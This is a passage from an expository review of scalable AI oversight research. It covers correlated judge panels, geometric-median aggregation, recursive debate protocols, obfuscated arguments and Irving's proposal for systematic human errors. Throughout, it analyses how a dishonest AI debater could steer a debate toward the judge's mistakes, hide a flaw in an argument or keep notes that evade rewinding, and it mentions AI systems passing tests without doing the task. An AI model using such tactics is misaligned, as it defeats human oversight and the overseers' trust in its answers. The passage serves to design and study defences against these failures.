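People appeared more independent of one another. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the questions. This estimate probably overstates their independence, because the answer most annotators chose counted as correct. A mistake shared by most annotators would have counted as correct too, and models that avoided it would have been marked wrong.

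Panels could also mix people and models. On Shi and colleagues' oversight questions, human committees and Anthropic's Sonnet model were both right on 49.8% of items and both wrong on 22.0%, which gives a correlation of about 0.39 between their errors. That is no lower than the average correlation between AI models in Kohli's main test. The comparison is loose, because the tasks were different and Shi and colleagues had looked for ones that were difficult for both people and AI, but it suggests that adding people to an AI panel does not guarantee independent errors.

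A more promising approach may be to vary the causes of the errors directly. Jurors could read separate debates on the same question, or one could check the sources while another checks the reasoning. The jurors would then have fewer misleading arguments in common. No experiment described here has tested this for AI oversight, and it would take more resources than showing everyone the same transcript.

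Developers would also need to measure whether the effort had worked. Kohli recommends calculating a panel's effective votes on questions with known answers, and found that the estimate became stable after about 200 items. However, a single average can hide differences between types of question. The same nine judges had 2.40 effective votes on items where neither sentence settled whether the other was true, but only 1.85 on contradictions. A panel that looks diverse on ordinary questions may also have almost no diversity on the outputs a trained system has learned to produce, so developers would need to repeat the measurement during training.

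### Can better ways of combining votes help?

If the judges remain correlated, a developer might try a better way of combining their votes. Kohli gave more weight to more accurate judges, which raised the panel's accuracy on the main test from 72.0% to 72.2%. Another standard method estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, without using the correct answers. It lowered accuracy to 70.7%, probably because it treated agreement on wrong answers as a sign of reliability. Across all four sets of questions, neither method recovered more than 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

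*RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) addresses a different problem, in which a few judges fail badly. For example, a judge may return a badly formatted reply that the software records as zero on every measure. On one of the paper's benchmarks, this happened in an average of 3.4% of judgments, and in 33% of the smallest judge's judgments on the multilingual prompts. One such failure can distort an ordinary average of the judges' scores.

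Their method replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores:

$$\hat y=\arg\min_y\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lVert y-y_i\rVert$$

Suppose three judges rate an answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and correctness. One gives it (3, 3) and another gives it (3, 4), but the third judge's reply fails and is recorded as (0, 0). The average is about (2.0, 2.3), which suggests a mediocre answer, while the geometric median is (3, 3).

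The geometric median can tolerate arbitrary failures as long as fewer than half of the judges fail. When the researchers replaced some scores with ones that were plausible on each measure but wrong in combination, the geometric median reduced error by about 19% compared with averaging. It did hundreds of times better than averaging when they inserted values far outside the rating scale, but checking that every score lies within the scale would also catch many of those. It had no advantage on ordinary random noise, which averaging already handles well.

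The basic theory assumes that most judges give roughly accurate scores and that judges fail independently. Acharya and colleagues extended it to correlated failures and measured a correlation of 0.45 to 0.53 in their own panels. Correlation makes it more likely that most of a panel fails on the same item. If three judges each fail 10% of the time, at least two fail on 2.8% of items when failures are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is at least 5.5%.

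When most judges share an error, the geometric median can be worse than the average. Suppose two judges each give a persuasive wrong answer (4, 4), while a third notices the mistake and gives it (1, 1). The average is (3, 3), so the careful judge's score lowers the reward. The geometric median is (4, 4), because the method discounts the careful judge's score as an outlier. Instead of discarding a strongly dissenting score, a developer could send the answer for closer review. That would not have caught the 29 items on which all nine of Kohli's judges chose the same wrong answer.

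## How do a judge's errors affect debates that break a question into parts?

A panel asks several judges about the same argument, whereas recursive debate splits a question into sub-questions and asks the judge about only a few of them, often just one. This could let a person oversee arguments far too long to read, but one wrong answer can then decide the whole debate.

### How a recursive debate works

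One debater, the proposer, makes a claim and splits it into sub-claims that would together establish it. The other, the challenger, picks a sub-claim to dispute. The proposer then splits that one, and they continue until they reach a sub-claim simple enough for the judge to decide. Whoever is right about that sub-claim wins the debate.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI system that has written a large change to a program. A debate about it might follow the branch in bold:

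- **The change is correct.**
  - The rest of the program still works.
  - **The new function returns the right value.**
    - The function's own steps are right.
    - **The library that it calls behaves as the proposer says.**
      - **The documentation matches the version of the library in use.**

The judge only has to check which version of the library is in use, without understanding the rest of the code. If every claim splits into $q$ sub-claims and the debate lasts $d$ rounds, the full tree ends in $q^d$ questions. With three sub-claims and four rounds there are 81, and the judge answers one of them. With two sub-claims at each split, 20 rounds are enough to narrow a million-step argument to a single step.

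The judge can ignore the other branches because the challenger chose not to dispute them. This is only safe if the challenger can find a false branch whenever there is one. In the original 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. They proved that a judge with limited time could then settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though perhaps only after an astronomically long time. The proposer states what the computer's memory would contain at the midpoint of the calculation, the challenger disputes one of the two halves, and they repeat this on the disputed half until a single step is left.

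### How little the judge has to read

Real AI systems don't have unlimited computing power, and an honest debater might need an impossibly long calculation to win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which an honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited power. The simplest version has three steps:

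1. The proposer writes out the whole argument.
2. The challenger points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else.

The judge answers the same number of questions however long the argument is. To train a model that drafts contracts, for example, a developer could show human raters a small, fixed number of sentences from each contract. The protocol also uses cross-examination, in which separate copies of a debater answer questions without seeing the earlier discussion. This makes it harder for the debater to keep a lie consistent.

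The saving applies only if a person could have checked the full argument, given enough time, and the proposer writes all of it down. In the software example, the proposer would have to document every part of the code so thoroughly that the documentation already answered any plausible criticism.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how much of a debate the judge must read. They counted in bits, where one bit is a single 0 or 1 in the question or the transcript. For a calculation with $s$ elementary steps, the judge needs at most

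$$\log_2 s+3$$

bits. The challenger's message names the disputed step, which takes $\log_2 s$ bits to read. The judge then reads the result that the proposer claimed for that step and the two inputs to it. This comes to about 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. The judge can't do much better, because a question whose answer depends on all $n$ bits of its input requires at least $\log_2 n$ bits, or about 20 for a million-bit input. Letting the judge choose at random what to read lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

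Most of these bits only indicate where to look. The judge's only real judgment is whether a single step follows from its inputs. The proof assumes that the judge never gets this wrong and that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Steering the debate toward a mistake

Suppose the software change is correct but the judge misreads the library's version number. The challenger wins, even if the judge would have answered every other question in the tree correctly. A dishonest challenger could steer toward this question, which is the danger Voudouris warns of. A simple calculation shows how recursion could make this danger worse.

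Suppose that the judge has a fixed wrong answer to 1% of final questions, and that these mistakes fall independently across the tree. If the debaters ended up at a final question at random, the judge would be wrong 1% of the time. But a dishonest challenger attacking a true claim can win if there is even one true final statement that the judge wrongly rejects. With two sub-claims at each split, these are the chances that the tree contains one:

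| Rounds | Final questions | Judge wrong on 0.1% | Judge wrong on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 1.6% | 14.9% |
| 7 | 128 | 12.0% | 72.4% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 64.1% | More than 99.9% |

Each extra round doubles the number of questions the judge can skip, but it also doubles the number of places where a challenger can look for a mistake.

A dishonest proposer can also exploit the judge by choosing how to split a false claim. It needs a split in which the only false final statement is one that the judge accepts. The challenger then can't win on any branch, because every other final statement is true. If each split has an independent 1% chance of working, a proposer that can search 100 of them has a 63% chance of finding one that works.

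Honest proposers can adapt as well, by splitting a true claim in a way that avoids the judge's mistakes. With 16 final questions and a 1% error rate, about 85% of the possible splits contain no mistake for a challenger to use. With 1,024 final questions, only about one in 30,000 has none. So this defence works much better for short arguments than for long ones.

These figures assume that debaters know where the judge goes wrong. A new debater wouldn't know this, but could learn it in training, where each verdict serves as a reward. Real mistakes would also cluster by topic, so some debates would offer many chances to exploit them and others none. Giving the final question to a jury helps if its members don't share the same mistake.

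Asking the judge every question would not always help. If a conclusion needs all 1,024 final statements to be true, a judge who wrongly rejects 1% of true statements would reject almost every true conclusion. The same judge would rarely get the conclusion wrong if it needed only a majority of them. The effect of an error therefore depends on the structure of the argument as well as on the debate.

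### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Recursive debate can fail even when the judge is always right. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument whose flaw is too hard to find.

Suppose a proposer gives a 1,000-step argument for a false conclusion. One step is wrong, but neither debater can tell which. The challenger knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false, but has to guess which step to dispute. 99.9% of the time, the chosen step is sound, the judge correctly says so, and the proposer wins. To have a 95% chance of exposing the flaw, the challenger would need the judge to check 950 steps, which removes nearly all the work saved by having the judge check only one.

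The judge can't simply believe a challenger who says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest challenger could use the same claim to defeat any long argument, however sound.

In the 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain a mathematical example from Barnes. Suppose a proposer claims that 8,051 is prime and splits this into the claims that no number from 2 to 30 divides it, that none from 31 to 60 does, and that none from 61 to 89 does. The last claim is false, because 8,051 is 83 × 97. A challenger can easily discover this because the number is small. If the number were hundreds of digits long, a quick test could show that it isn't prime, but no known method could find its factors in a reasonable time. Both debaters would know that one of the ranges contains a factor, but not which one.

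According to the same paper, obfuscated arguments also arose in earlier experiments without anyone planning them. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem because the proposer must write out steps small enough for the challenger to check one by one. But this loses the main advantage of recursion, that debaters can expand only the part of an argument they disagree about.

### Replacing objections with probabilities

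Prover-estimator debate, the protocol introduced in the 2025 paper, keeps the recursion but no longer requires anyone to locate the flaw. The prover answers the question and splits it into sub-claims, as before. The other debater, the estimator, only says how likely things are to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
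2. The prover splits the question into a few sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. The prover picks one sub-claim to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat the process with that sub-claim. In the last round, the judge answers the remaining question.

In each round, the protocol compares the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with the one implied by its new probabilities for the sub-claims. The prover earns a reward proportional to the gap, but only if it correctly said whether the earlier probability was too high or too low. The estimator loses the same amount. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces the new probabilities.

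In the 1,000-step example, the estimator can report that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the flawed one. The conclusion then has no chance of being right, even though each step has a 99.9% chance. The prover can't locate the flaw either, so it will almost certainly pick a sound step, where the estimator's probability is off by only 0.1 percentage points. The dishonest argument therefore receives almost no reward.

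The estimator could not do this if it had to treat the steps as independent. The chance that 1,000 independent steps are all right, at 99.9% each, is

$$0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37$$

so the estimator would have to give a conclusion it knows to be false a 37% chance. The protocol does not assume that separate pieces of evidence are independent, and lets the estimator describe how they are related. The drawback is that the number of combinations doubles with every sub-claim. Ten sub-claims have 1,024 combinations, but 1,000 would have far too many to list. A long argument would have to go through several rounds with a few sub-claims in each.

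### Why the argument has to be stable

An estimator could also use doubt dishonestly. By casting a little doubt on every step of a sound argument, it could make the conclusion look doubtful without being far wrong about any step. To prevent this, the guarantee for honest provers covers only arguments that are stable, which means that small errors about the sub-claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. An argument is stable with parameter $\rho$ if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$,

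$$\Pr(\text{the conclusion changes})\le\rho\,\varepsilon$$

This must hold no matter how the errors are correlated. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which led to a mistake in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the mistake, and a version dated July 2026 contains the new definition.

One of the paper's examples is a claim that most studies show a drug to be effective. Suppose that there are 99 studies, so the claim needs at least 50 in its favour. The value of $\rho$ depends on the size of the majority:

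| Studies in favour | Errors needed to overturn the claim | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 |

A chain of 99 steps that must all be right has a $\rho$ of 99. Mathematical proofs often take this form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check proofs and using debate for less exact claims. It is reasonable to distrust an argument that combines many rough human judgments and fails if any one of them is wrong.

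The researchers proved two main results. If an honest prover has a stable argument and can correctly answer every sub-claim in it, its expected reward is at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

whatever the estimator does. And against any prover, some estimator can keep the average reward to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions that the prover answers correctly. A prover that is right on 60% of questions can therefore earn only about 60% of the guaranteed honest reward. Training should then favour correct answers, and a developer could tell from the average reward whether it had worked.

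The second result doesn't require stability, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by making its argument fragile. But an honest prover that can find only fragile arguments also loses, so the protocol rejects some true claims. The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, so a prover could still get away with a wrong answer to a particular one. The estimator's strategy also has to respond to the prover's, and the proof's upper bound on the computation the estimator needs contains the factor $2^{3q}$, which is 512 for three sub-claims and over a billion for ten. The actual requirement may be far lower, but the researchers had not yet tested the protocol on language models.

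### The sensitive-debate protocol

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) proposed a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. The proposer splits a claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The challenger works out how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes ($\rho$). If $\rho$ is above an agreed limit, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise the challenger picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate continues with that one.

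The random choice favours the sub-claims that matter most. The challenger gives each sub-claim $i$ a weight $t_i\ge 0$, choosing the weights so that their total is as small as possible while

$$\sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1$$

for every group $B$ of sub-claims whose answers, if all reversed, would change the conclusion. The smallest possible total is $\rho$. The challenger then picks each sub-claim with probability $t_i/\rho$.

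Suppose a proposer says that 66 of 99 studies support a claim, when in fact at most 49 do. At least 17 of the proposer's 66 claims about individual studies must then be false, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, and the total is about 3.9. A challenger who doesn't know which ones are false can pick one of the 66 at random and will land on a false one at least 17 times in 66, or about 26% of the time.

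The same reasoning applies at every level. If the proposer's conclusion is wrong, its wrong answers form a group whose correction would change the conclusion. That group has a total weight of at least 1, so the challenger picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$. Over $d$ rounds, the chance of reaching a false final statement and exposing it is at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d}}$$

With $\rho=4$ and three rounds, a single debate has a one in 64 chance of exposing a false claim. Repeating the debate 293 times would raise that chance to 99%. With 99 sub-claims at every split, checking the whole tree would take 970,299 questions.

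This improves on prover-estimator debate in three ways. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable. The challenger needs to understand only how the sub-claims support the conclusion, not how likely each one is to be true.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. The number of questions must grow roughly in line with $\rho^d$. To improve on this, researchers would have to assume more about how people judge. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a method that needs no second debater. According to Li and colleagues, this method works if changing a small share of the judge's answers would not change the result, or if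 the answers follow a particular algebraic pattern. Human judgments seem unlikely to follow such a pattern.

### Which protocols tolerate a mistaken judge?

Most of these proofs count the judge's answer to a final question as correct by definition. The exception is a version of doubly-efficient debate from the 2023 paper, which allows for random error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The proposer leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of people would say it has a clear flaw. If the challenger objects, many raters say whether the study has a clear flaw. The proposer wins if the share who say it does is close enough to three quarters.

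The honest side wins at least 60% of such debates, and repeating them makes the result more reliable. The proof requires that the conclusion not be too sensitive to the raters' answers. If the probability of each answer changes by up to one percentage point, the probability of the conclusion must change by less than $K$ points. The number of answers needed grows with $K^2$ but not with the length of the argument. The published protocol still needs about 20 million answers to the disputed question when $K=1$. The researchers did not try to minimize this number, so a practical version might need far fewer.

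Asking more raters does not help with systematic error. If three quarters of people see a flaw in a sound study, the protocol treats the prediction of three quarters as correct, and the proposer can leave the study out. The table compares what the theorems cover:

| Result | Random judge errors | Systematic judge errors |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate, basic version | Not covered | Not covered |
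| Doubly-efficient debate, random-error version | Covered if $K$ is small | Not covered |
| Logarithmic limit on reading | Not covered | Not covered |
| Prover-estimator debate | Not covered | Not covered |
| Sensitive debate | Not covered | Not covered |

Even so, limiting sensitivity should give some protection against isolated mistakes. In the example with 66 studies, a dishonest proposer needs the judge to miss at least 17 false statements. If the judge accepts each false statement with an independent probability of 1%, the debate can still expose almost all of them. But if the 17 studies share a statistical flaw that the judge never notices, the judge can miss all 17 false statements for the same reason, so requiring that many no longer hinders the proposer.

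Repeating the debate creates a problem for honest proposers. Suppose the judge is wrong on 1% of final questions and a random number generator, not the challenger, picks the branches. Over 293 debates, a proposer with a true claim would have about a 95% chance of losing at least once. A single loss therefore doesn't prove that a claim is false.

If the judge's errors were random, an honest proposer would lose about 1% of debates and a dishonest one at least 2.5%, so counting losses over around 1,500 debates would usually be enough to tell them apart. With systematic errors, the dishonest proposer could place its false statements where the judge would accept them, and might lose no more often than the honest one. In their 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error to future work. For errors whose location nobody knows, they refer to a separate proposal in Irving's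 *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight* (2025).

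## Can a debate protocol tolerate errors when nobody knows where they are?

Most proofs about debate assume the judge answers the final question correctly. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked whether debate could still work if the judge gave wrong answers to a limited but arbitrary set of questions. Geoffrey Irving, one of those researchers, sketched a possible answer in May 2025 in *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight*. The short post contains no formal proof, but it directly addresses systematic errors that nobody can locate.

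### How much error the proposal allows

Irving models the human judge as an oracle, which answers any question but whose workings nobody can inspect. In symbols,

$$H: X\to\Delta Y$$

where $X$ is the set of questions, $Y$ is the set of answers and $\Delta Y$ is the set of probability distributions over those answers. For example, if people call a certain study sound 80% of the time, $H$ gives "sound" a probability of 80% for that study. The judge makes a systematic error when $H$ favours the wrong answer.

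A procedure $M$ puts questions to $H$ and combines the answers. For instance, $H$ might judge whether each study of a drug is sound, and $M$ would report whether most of them are. Running $M$ in full would take too long, so debate serves as a shortcut to its result. But if errors in the human answers make that result wrong, even a perfect shortcut will give the wrong result.

When researchers know where the judge goes wrong, they may be able to fix it directly, perhaps by sending those questions to a specialist. For the remaining errors, Irving assumes only that there are not too many:

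$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}(H\text{ is wrong on }x)\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is a probability distribution over questions, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on errors. If $\mu$ gives equal weight to a million questions and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the judge may be wrong about up to 10,000 of them. The errors could all concern the same topic or have the same cause.

### Letting the critic overrule the judge

In Irving's protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob, the critic, tries to refute it. Bob chooses a set of questions to reject, with a total weight of at most $\varepsilon$ under $\mu$. Whenever the debate puts one of these questions to the judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any other.

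Suppose Alice's claim is false but the judge's mistakes make it look true. If Bob replaced every mistaken answer with the right one, her argument would fail. The mistakes have a total weight of at most $\varepsilon$, so Bob is allowed to do this. He doesn't need to know which answers are mistaken, because any permitted set of replacements that overturns the argument will do, and the assumption guarantees that one exists.

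The drawback is that Bob can also replace correct answers. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when some argument for her claim survives every permitted set of replacements. She can present such an argument if one exists, and otherwise Bob can find a permitted set that overturns whatever she presents. A true claim therefore loses if every argument for it can be overturned this way.

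Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is 1% and that the judge's answers all support Alice. The outcome depends on how many answers Bob must replace and how much weight those questions have:

| Alice's claim rests on | Weight of each question | Answers Bob must replace | Total weight | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.6% | 1 | 0.6% | Bob |
| The majority of three | 0.6% | 2 | 1.2% | Alice |
| The majority of three | 0.4% | 2 | 0.8% | Bob |

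Alice also needs a margin for the judge's real mistakes. Suppose Bob can replace only one answer and Alice cites three sound studies. If the judge wrongly calls one flawed and Bob rejects another, only one still supports her, and she loses although her claim is true. With five sound studies, she would have three left and win. An honest debater can therefore be sure of winning only if her argument can withstand errors with a total weight of $2\varepsilon$.

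### Which questions should count?

Irving distinguishes two distributions that $\mu$ could represent. The natural distribution might consist of the questions people normally receive, while the induced distribution consists of the questions that trained debaters put to the judge. A judge who is right about 990,000 of a million ordinary questions could still be wrong about every question in a debate if the debaters draw them all from the other 10,000.

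More generally, if each question comes up in a debate at most $k$ times as often as it ordinarily does, the judge's error rate in the debate is at most $k\varepsilon$. Drawing only from the 10,000 makes each of them 100 times as common, enough to raise an error rate of 1% to 100%. As Irving points out, a low error rate on ordinary questions therefore doesn't make debate safe.

In theory, the rejection rule solves this if Bob's allowance is also based on ordinary questions, because all 10,000 mistakes would fit within it. But Alice would lose nearly every debate, because Bob could overturn a unanimous vote of 19,999 answers by replacing 10,000 of them. She would need at least 20,001 answers in her favour, and few arguments have that much separate support. Questions that almost never come up in ordinary life would also have almost no weight, so Bob could reject a great many of them at once.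 Overseeing advanced AI may involve many such questions.

The alternative is to base both the error limit and Bob's allowance on the distribution of questions asked in the debate. If a debate draws evenly on 100 questions, an allowance of 1% covers just one. Developers can also observe this distribution by watching the trained debaters, whereas they may not know the natural one. But they must assume that the judge is wrong on at most 1% of the questions the debaters have learned to ask. Training could undermine this assumption, because it rewards debaters for finding questions on which the judge's mistakes help them. The distribution also shifts during training, so an error rate measured early might not apply later.

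Developers can't safely use the judge's error rate on ordinary questions to decide how many corrections Bob needs in a debate, because the debate's questions may come from a different distribution. Suppose they know only that the judge is right about 99% of ordinary questions, and they let Bob correct the judge on 1% of the debate's questions. In a debate with 100 questions, the judge could be wrong about all of them, and Bob could correct only one.

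Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute face the same problem in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out what would have to be true for debate to justify trusting an AI system. They assume that human input is reliable enough over "the relevant distribution of human-judged queries". Developers could have the protocol withhold a verdict when its questions become too unusual, but then it couldn't help with unfamiliar problems.

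### Using a frozen copy of the critic

Bob can't simply write down a list of the questions to reject. There are about $10^{30}$ possible questions that are only 100 bits long, and real questions are much longer. Irving suggests using a frozen copy of Bob, nicknamed Cliff, in place of the list:

1. Alice and Bob receive the question under debate.
2. The developers save a copy of Bob's internal state at that moment. This copy is Cliff.
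3. They draw sample questions from $\mu$ and ask Cliff whether to reject each one, to check that the share of rejections is no more than $\varepsilon$.
4. Alice and Bob hold the debate. If Cliff rejects a question meant for the judge, Bob supplies the answer.
5. The developers restore Cliff to the saved state after every question.

Restoring Cliff prevents its decisions from depending on earlier questions. Otherwise it could reject very few questions during the check and many more during the debate. The check needs fairly few questions. With a limit of 1% and 3,000 sample questions, a copy at the limit would reject about 30, while one that rejected twice as many as allowed would reject about 60.

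Because the developers make the copy before the debate begins, Alice can choose an argument that avoids the questions Cliff will reject. With unlimited computing power, this gives her no advantage over having to argue first, because she could present all her arguments together as alternatives, and Bob would have to overturn every one. With limited computing power, she might not be able to find or present them all.

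The unsolved problem is that Cliff may need to work out a great deal in advance. A recursive debate splits a question into parts, and Cliff has to decide whether to reject sub-questions that neither debater has raised yet. Irving considered building Cliff up gradually as the debate moves from a question to its parts, but did not know how.

The obstacle is that different branches of a debate can depend on the same question. Suppose two claims about a piece of software both depend on which version of a library it uses. If each branch had its own share of the allowance, Bob might reject the question in one branch and accept it in the other. The same fact could then count as true in one branch and false in the other. To prevent this, Bob would have to plan for both branches together, which building Cliff gradually was meant to avoid.

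Another problem is that limited computing power restricts Bob to sets of questions with reasonably short descriptions, and the judge's actual mistakes may not form such a set. Irving suspected that researchers could still prove something meaningful about this case, but he was not confident.

### Can anyone measure the error rate?

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, asked in a comment on the post how anyone could determine $\varepsilon$ by experiment. Many of the questions developers want people to answer have no ground truth to check the answers against.

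Irving offered two possibilities. In some cases, a team with more time and expertise can give more accurate answers than the usual judge, so developers who know $\mu$ could learn something about $\varepsilon$ by comparing the two sets of answers. They could also raise $\varepsilon$ until the debate stops making useful progress and then lower it a little, though Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

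Comparing a judge with a more careful team reveals only the errors that the team doesn't share. If the judge is wrong on 3% of questions, and the team makes the same mistake on two thirds of those and no other mistakes, the two will disagree on only 1% of questions. Irving gives AI safety research as an example of where the protocol could be used, but Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, argue that research on aligning AI involves many fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Shared errors may therefore be especially common in the work for which people most want a reliable protocol.

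Choosing the largest $\varepsilon$ that keeps debates useful doesn't measure how often the judge is wrong. Suppose debates stop being useful once Bob can reject more than 1% of questions, but the judge is wrong on 3%. The developers would settle on a limit of just under 1%, and Bob would be unable to correct most of the mistakes, though the debates could still appear to work well.

Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, objected that people's error rates depend on whether they are tired, rushed or being manipulated. The model can represent this only if everything the judge has read and experienced counts as part of the question. The same sub-question might then be safe after a neutral introduction and dangerous after a manipulative one.

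*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* deals with this by making a stronger assumption. A person questions a single model and accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks. The paper assumes that the chance of the person passing a false claim stays below a limit on each check, whatever the model has said before. If that limit were 20%, a false claim would pass five checks at most about 0.03% of the time. But if a blind spot makes the person always accept a certain false claim, the assumption fails for that claim and the five checks provide no protection.

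### Do hard questions have robust arguments?

Wei Dai's second question was which claims have arguments that can survive an $\varepsilon$-fraction of errors. He gave a pessimistic example, though he wasn't sure how relevant it was. It replaces the human judge with an oracle that can correctly determine whether any computer program will eventually stop. Alice and Bob debate whether a particular program stops, and Alice can't prove it either way without asking the oracle.

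If $\mu$ gives equal weight to every program, the programs relevant to this question are a tiny fraction. Bob can reject them all and still have nearly all of the allowance left, so Alice loses even though every answer from the oracle is correct. Irving's reply did not address this example.

The example assumes that Bob chooses what to reject after seeing the question, which the version with the frozen copy allows. It also depends on $\mu$ covering every possible program. If $\mu$ covered only questions relevant to the program under debate, Bob could reject no more than 1% of them. But the judge would then have to be right about 99% of the questions on each topic separately. Someone who is wrong about 1% of questions overall might be wrong about 30% of those on one difficult topic, so this solution requires a much stronger assumption about people.

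Claims backed by many separate studies can have robust arguments, but long proofs usually don't. *How to Avoid Debate* suggests making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people. This should help when mistakes depend on the wording or the person. If most people make the same mistake however the question is worded, Alice would need a different kind of evidence.

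### How close do later protocols come?

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a protocol that works when the debaters have limited computing power and the judge makes mistakes in arbitrary places. Several later results solve parts of the problem.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi) uses a closely related condition, $\varepsilon$-robustness. A computation is $\varepsilon$-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers it uses are wrong. Because this fraction refers only to the computation's own answers, the definition doesn't require a separate distribution $\mu$.

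In one version of their method, a single AI system commits to a full list of answers and proves that they lead to its result. The judge then checks about $2/\varepsilon$ of the answers at random. If the result is wrong, more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers must be false, so the chance that the judge finds none of them is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon}\le e^{-2}\approx 0.14$$

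When $\varepsilon$ is 1%, the judge makes 200 checks, however long the list is. Chen and colleagues explain that Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already proved that no such method can work for every computation. The difficult cases are results that depend on every answer being right. Chen and colleagues left open which real oversight tasks are robust.

This proof assumes the judge's answers are correct and that the only false answers are ones the AI system made up. But a robust computation can also tolerate some human error. Suppose a result stays correct with errors in up to 3% of its answers, and the judge is wrong on at most 1%. That leaves 2% for false answers from the AI system, so the judge needs 100 checks instead of about 67. This reasoning is simplest when the questions are fixed in advance. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the AI system could use a few false answers to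 steer the computation toward questions the judge gets wrong.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of checking more efficient with a technique similar to Irving's frozen copy. After the AI system prepares its list of answers, the checking program saves the system's state. The program requests one item, then restores the saved state before requesting another, so the system can't adapt an answer to the other questions. This fails if the system can store notes somewhere that the program doesn't restore, and Cliff would have the same weakness.

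They tested the method on images of handwritten digits, replacing the human judge with a simple classifier that guessed a digit from six pixels. Each computation asked the classifier about many random sets of pixels from one image and took a majority vote. The computations used between 256 and about 67 million answers, but the checking program typically needed only 74 to 80 of them. For the largest computations, the AI system's side took about 60 times as long as simply running the computation.

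The experiment also shows why robustness alone isn't enough. The classifier's answers counted as correct by definition. If it classified a badly written 4 as a 9 on most sets of pixels, the protocol would confirm that the digit was a 9.

The sensitive-debate protocol of Li and colleagues allows for debaters with limited computing power but not for a mistaken judge. Even so, it's possible to estimate how much human error it could absorb. With a perfect judge, it catches a dishonest proposer in at least $1/\rho^d$ of debates, where $d$ is the number of rounds and $\rho$ limits how sensitive each step may be to mistakes. Now suppose that the judge is wrong about a share $\varepsilon$ of final questions. An honest proposer might lose that share of debates, and a dishonest one might escape in the same share. Repeating the debate is certain to tell them apart only if

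$$\varepsilon<\frac{1}{\rho^d}-\varepsilon,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \varepsilon<\frac{1}{2\rho^d}$$

With $\rho=4$, the judge's error rate would have to stay below these limits:

| Rounds | Debates in which a perfect judge catches a false claim | Limit on the judge's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 25% | 12.5% |
| 3 | At least 1.6% | 0.78% |
| 5 | At least 0.10% | 0.05% |

A short debate could therefore tolerate a fairly unreliable judge, but a five-round debate would need one who is wrong on fewer than one in 2,000 questions. The judge would also have to be this accurate on whatever final questions result from how the proposer splits the claim, which brings back the problem of the induced distribution.

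## Which judgments can be handed to a mechanical checker?

A long recursive debate may need a judge who almost never makes a mistake. A computer can be that reliable when fixed rules settle the question, as they now do for some of the hardest questions in mathematics. Software tests and other automatic checks apply to more kinds of work but are less conclusive, and AI systems have learned to pass them without doing the task.

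### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. For example, a proof can infer "B" from "if A, then B" and "A", but the kernel rejects a step that infers "A" from "if A, then B" and "B", however plausible A may be.

On the card problem, most people concluded that Mary has an ace. No rule leads from the premises to that conclusion, so the kernel would reject any attempted proof of it, regardless of readers' intuitions about the argument, how confident it sounds, or how believable its conclusion is.

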